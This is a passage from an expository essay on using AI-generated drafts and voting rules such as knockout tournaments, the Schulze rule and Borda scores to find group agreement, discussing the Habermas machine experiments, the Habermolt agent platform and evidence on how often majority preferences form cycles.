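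Both versions can succeed where taking the most common answer fails, because the correct answer only has to appear and win its comparisons. They also work for open-ended writing, where every answer may be different.

Later work adapted tournaments to rank the models themselves. Xu and colleagues place a new model on a leaderboard by matching it with opponents near its current estimated strength, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. This takes five matches for a leaderboard of 20 models, and the rankings agreed with people's votes almost as well as rankings from a full round robin did.

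### Right answers and conflicting values

The knockout theorem also applies to voters if a randomly chosen person makes each comparison. The set of correct answers is replaced by a set of responses that each beat every response outside the set by at least some fixed gap. Under the same bound, the bracket returns a member of that set with high probability.

For a science question, the set might be a tenth of the model's output and exclude every mistake, but for a divided group it may exclude nothing. On the circle of voters described earlier, the only such set is the whole circle, so any choice satisfies the guarantee. The same is true of any slate whose Smith set contains every response.

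A judge's choice between proofs also means something different from a resident's choice between statements. If a judge picks the correct proof 60 percent of the time, the other 40 percent are errors, and a majority over many attempts removes them. If 60 percent of residents prefer one bus-lane statement, the other 40 percent aren't mistaken, and asking more residents only measures the split more precisely. An answer key can also reveal which questions a judge systematically gets wrong, but there is no answer key for what an association should say. Benchmark gains from knockout selection are therefore good evidence that tournaments can filter out errors, but very little evidence that they can settle a conflict of values.

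### Where personas can stand in for people

Simulated electorates are well suited to questions about sample size. Given a complete table of preferences, the loss from seeing only 20 voters and 20 statements comes from sampling, regardless of whether people or a model filled in the table. A group could use such a simulation to rehearse a procedure, find programming errors, or test whether 50 drafts do noticeably better than 20. The results will still depend on how the simulated opinions are arranged. Small samples are more likely to be enough when large coalitions are rare, so the samples of 20 that worked for Chooi and colleagues might be too small for a town with two firm camps.

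Adding personas cannot correct an error they all share. Suppose 55 percent of real residents prefer y to z, but the model underestimates support for y by 10 percentage points. A panel of simulated voters will then favour z by 55 to 45, and enlarging the panel makes the wrong majority look more certain. Matching the personas to census data doesn't rule this out, because two people with the same age, job and income can rank the same paragraphs differently, and the model has to infer which differences matter to them.

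Simulated votes already decide which drafts people see. In the Habermas machine, as Chooi and colleagues describe it, a model predicts how each member would rank the drafts in four sets of 16, and the members vote only on the predicted winner from each set. They never see the other 60 drafts, so they cannot correct a wrong prediction about them.

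## Evidence from human groups and deployed systems

Simulated voters can't show whether real people would accept the statement that a procedure selects. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas machine with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, participants discussed public questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a private opinion, averaging 65 words, and the machine used these opinions to draft group statements. The members ranked the drafts, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked revised drafts.

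### Two selection stages and the Schulze rule

The machine narrows its drafts in the two stages that Chooi and colleagues describe. It first uses the members' written opinions to predict how they would rank the drafts in each of four sets of 16, and counts the predicted rankings as votes to pick a winner from each set. It then counts the members' own rankings of the four winners.

Both counts use the Schulze rule, which resolves majority cycles by comparing paths between responses. A path from y to z is a series of responses, starting with y and ending with z, in which each beats the next. Its strength is the smallest margin of victory along it. Response y defeats z if the strongest path from y to z is stronger than the strongest path back. The rule selects a response that no other defeats in this sense, and at least one always exists. A Condorcet winner always wins because no path leads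 to it. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian software project among the organisations that have adopted the rule.

A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, shows how the rule works. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The path from Hutchinson through Resnick to Manigo has a strength of 299, while the direct path back has a strength of 46. Hutchinson's direct path to Resnick also has a strength of 299, while the path back through Manigo has a strength of 46. Hutchinson therefore wins. In a three-way cycle like this one, the rule in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

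In a group of five, the only possible margins are one, three and five votes, so paths can easily tie. In the five-draft example, every path into or out of draft a has a strength of one vote. The rule leaves a, b and c tied, so the group needs another way to choose among them.

If the predictions are right, a draft that would beat all of the machine's 63 other drafts wins its set of 16 and then the final. But the members vote on only four drafts, so their votes can't confirm that the winner would beat all the others, and a winner among 16 may still lose to almost a third of the model's output.

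### Endorsement and agreement

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, so they are a modest benchmark.

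According to the paper's summary, outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. However, the detailed results show no statistical difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the judges did find them clearer and more informative.

Criticism improved the drafts. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised winner to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever they had spent more time on, the researchers ran 50 more groups in which some of the later drafts ignored the criticisms. Members still ranked the drafts that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

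Deliberation also moved people towards agreement. In the first main set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Another 75 groups, whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, showed no such shift. But groups also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from this form of mediation rather than from AI.

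The same team repeated the test with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement rose again, and on five of nine questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

A later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the machine's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election, based on tests that removed parts of the system. Removing the election takes away both the predicted rankings and the vote count, so the result doesn't show that Schulze works better than Borda or any other rule. With only four statements and five voters, many rules would probably pick the same winner in most groups.

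### What happened to minority opinions

About 77 percent of the rounds in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To measure whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into an embedding and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement's position on that line.

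Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A plausible explanation is that the winning initial statement leaned towards the majority and drew criticism from the minority, which the revision then addressed.

These figures measure where the text lies between two positions, not whether the minority would accept it. A statement could lie at the right point between them and still contain a sentence that two of the five members find intolerable. The figures are also averages, so they don't resolve the earlier objection that the Schulze rule lets three members overrule the other two in a particular group.

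Other critics question the goal of agreement itself. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Palomo Hernández, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises its argument: the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule all encode views about what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never proposed steering deliberation towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it because it reports their disagreement fairly. That seems right for a statement of opinion, but a residents' association that has to take a position on a bus lane can't do so by listing both sides.

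### A public platform where agents vote

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) applies the Schulze rule to a pool of statements that can keep growing. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and can then join deliberations without them. Agents rank the existing statements and can add a new one if they think an important position is missing. By May 2026, the platform had held 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

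In an open pool, unlike a fixed slate, new statements can arrive after agents have ranked the existing ones, so the earlier rankings omit them. Habermolt inserts each new statement at the median rank in every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but in a small pool it can decide the result. Suppose three agents rank three statements so that each statement comes first, second and third once. A new statement inserted in second place in every ranking beats all three by two votes to one before any agent has considered it, while one inserted in third place loses to all three.

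The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents worked from their notes and 0.649 when they had interviewed the user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the interviewed users may differ from the rest. Even so, agreement among a majority of these agents is weak evidence that a majority of their users would agree.

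### How often majorities form cycles

National elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, a party or candidate that beats each of the others in a majority vote between the two. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) studied surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The study turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair. Only the 2011 presidential election in Peru had no Condorcet winner, and one appeared after the survey was weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

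They also examined all 8,099 trios of parties or candidates in these elections and found cycles in five, or 0.06 percent. In a large electorate, completely random rankings would produce cycles in 8.8 percent of trios, or about 710 here. A second random model treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely. According to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), it predicts a cycle one time in 16, or about 506 here. Both models overestimate the rate by a factor of more than 100.

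Real voters differ from random ones mainly because ideology structures their preferences. People gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, and few ranked the centrist party in a trio last. But the left–right scale did not capture all of their opinions. Two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe the ratings in 83 percent of the elections, and in theory even two can produce cycles almost everywhere.

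An election offers at most a few points in that space, whereas a language model can generate texts that fall between them. The survey results are therefore weaker evidence about a long slate of drafts than about a contest between nine parties. Even if only 0.06 percent of trios were cyclic, a slate of 1,000 drafts would contain about 100,000 cyclic trios. These cycles would prevent a majority winner only if every draft lost to at least one other.

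Todd and Volić counted Condorcet winners in recorded ballots from political elections and from 22,309 polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website that any group can use. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a more varied collection, in which sports results, such as those of Formula 1 races, also count as elections.

| Data | Without a Condorcet winner | Source |
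|---|---|---|
| 328 Australian elections | 0% | Todd and Volić |
| 538 US elections | 0.4% | Todd and Volić |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 1.3% | Todd and Volić |
| 22,309 online polls | 26.4% | Todd and Volić |
| Varied collection, all datasets | 14% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |
| Varied collection, city rankings only | 63% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |

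Ties explain part of the higher figures. In the varied collection, 8 percent of elections have an option that never loses but ties with at least one other. In another 6 percent, every option loses to at least one other, so there must be a majority cycle. For city rankings, the same calculation gives a cycle in 35 percent of cases.

Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles in the online polls. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, so they are closer to a residents' association vote than a national election is. Ties are common in small groups. Ten people choosing at random between two options would split evenly about 25 percent of the time. With nine options and a large electorate, random rankings would leave about 45 percent of polls without a winner. Only 26.4 percent of the online polls had no winner, even counting ties, but that share is still high enough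 that an association needs a rule for such cases.

### How missing answers hide or create cycles

When a survey respondent had not rated a party, Barbaro and Kurella first placed that party at the bottom of the respondent's ranking. They then tried using the party's median rating instead, which sometimes changed the winner but hardly affected how often cycles appeared. The treatment of equal ratings mattered more in a few cases. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents to Iceland's 2003 survey, about 11 percent of the samples had cyclic majorities. The figure fell to 2 percent after they broke ties by adding small random amounts to the ratings.

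Narrow majorities alone rarely produced cycles, because the same people had judged all the parties. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by eight. Resampling would create a cycle if it reversed both results, but that would take extra respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. Only 50 of the 938 had this ranking, so resampling was very unlikely to add enough of them.

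This protection disappears if different people judge each pair. Suppose 60 percent of a population prefers x to y, 60 percent prefers y to z, and 60 percent prefers x to z, so there is no cycle. If a different randomly chosen person answers for each pair, the three answers form a cycle 24 percent of the time. With three people per pair, the majority answers form a cycle 23 percent of the time. The rate falls to 13 percent with 25 people per pair and 2 percent with 101.

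Data used to train language models usually contain too few comparisons to reveal preference cycles. Halpern and colleagues describe the data as sparse comparisons from a small group of evaluators. If each prompt has only two responses, the data can't contain a cycle, whatever people prefer. If there are more responses but only a random tenth of the pairs have been compared, only about one trio of responses in a thousand has all three comparisons.

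No one seems to have published how often majority preferences cycle when people judge language-model outputs. Measuring this would require several people to rank the same three or more responses to each prompt. The Habermas machine experiments collected this kind of data, and the rankings are public. If the five members of each group had ranked their four statements at random, about 14 percent of the votes would have had no Condorcet winner. Comparing this with the actual figure would directly test whether opinions about generated statements resemble random rankings or elections. The test would cover only small sets of statements, though, and only statements that had already won a simulated election.

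### Platforms with an open pool of statements

People were choosing from open-ended collections of text before language models could write them. All Our Ideas, a website for public consultations, shows a participant two ideas drawn at random from a pool and asks which is better. Participants can also add their own ideas. The site gives each idea a score from 0 to 100, which estimates its Borda score when D is the pool of ideas.

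Borda scores can be estimated even when most pairs of ideas have never been compared. Suppose the pool contains 500 ideas and 1,000 people each compare 20 pairs. That gives 20,000 answers for 124,750 possible pairs, so about 85 percent of pairs receive no vote. Few majorities are known, and participants have compared all three pairs in only about 0.3 percent of trios. But each idea appears in an average of 80 comparisons, enough to estimate its Borda score to within about 11 points with 95 percent confidence.

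The site can therefore produce a useful ranking without determining the majority tournament. But the ranking shares the weaknesses of Borda's rule, so a campaign that adds many weak ideas could raise the score of any idea that does especially well against them.

On Polis, participants see one submitted statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. Low and colleagues describe this as "pairwise voting", but participants don't compare two statements. The platform then groups people with similar voting patterns and shows where the groups agree or differ. Chooi and colleagues say that Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, present statements using a bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that are popular in every group.

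Bridging can overrule a large majority. Suppose 80 percent of participants belong to one group and 20 percent to another. Statement x has the support of 90 percent of the larger group and 10 percent of the smaller, or 74 percent of all participants. Statement y has the support of 60 percent of each group. Ranking by total support would put x first, but ranking by support in the less supportive group would put y first. Unlike the proportional veto core, this second method protects only the groups that the platform identifies.

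Agreement also reveals little about which of two statements people prefer. If 30 percent agree only with x, 20 percent agree only with y, and the rest answer the same way for both, then P(x,y), the share who prefer x to y, could be anywhere between 30 and 80 percent. Counting agreements can't reveal a cycle either. If everyone answers every question, more people agree only with x than only with y exactly when x has more supporters in total, so these comparisons always follow a single order, even when full rankings would form a cycle.

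Participants don't answer every question. If the pool has 500 statements and each of 1,000 people sees a random 25, an average of only 2.4 people see any given pair. If only their answers were used to compare the two statements, different people would again be judging each pair, which can create apparent cycles. Reporting one score per statement avoids these cycles, but it also hides any real ones.

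### Texts that nobody saw

A recorded vote compares only texts that someone wrote and showed to voters. Even a Condorcet winner in an election might have lost to a party that didn't stand. Similarly, the rankings from the Habermas machine experiments don't show how a winning statement would have done against one the model could have written but didn't.

The comparison with human mediators gives limited evidence of how the machine's statement fares against texts the machine didn't write. Members preferred the mediator's statement 44 percent of the time, even though the mediator was an amateur who had written only one and the machine's statement had already won a simulated election. The experiment doesn't show how the machine's statement would have done against a professional mediator's best draft, or against the best of a hundred amateur attempts.

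Letting new authors add statements helps only if they contribute something different. On Habermolt, the agents that users ran themselves presumably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were as alike as those from the platform's own agents. If every author overlooks the same compromise, no one can tell from the voting record that it is missing.
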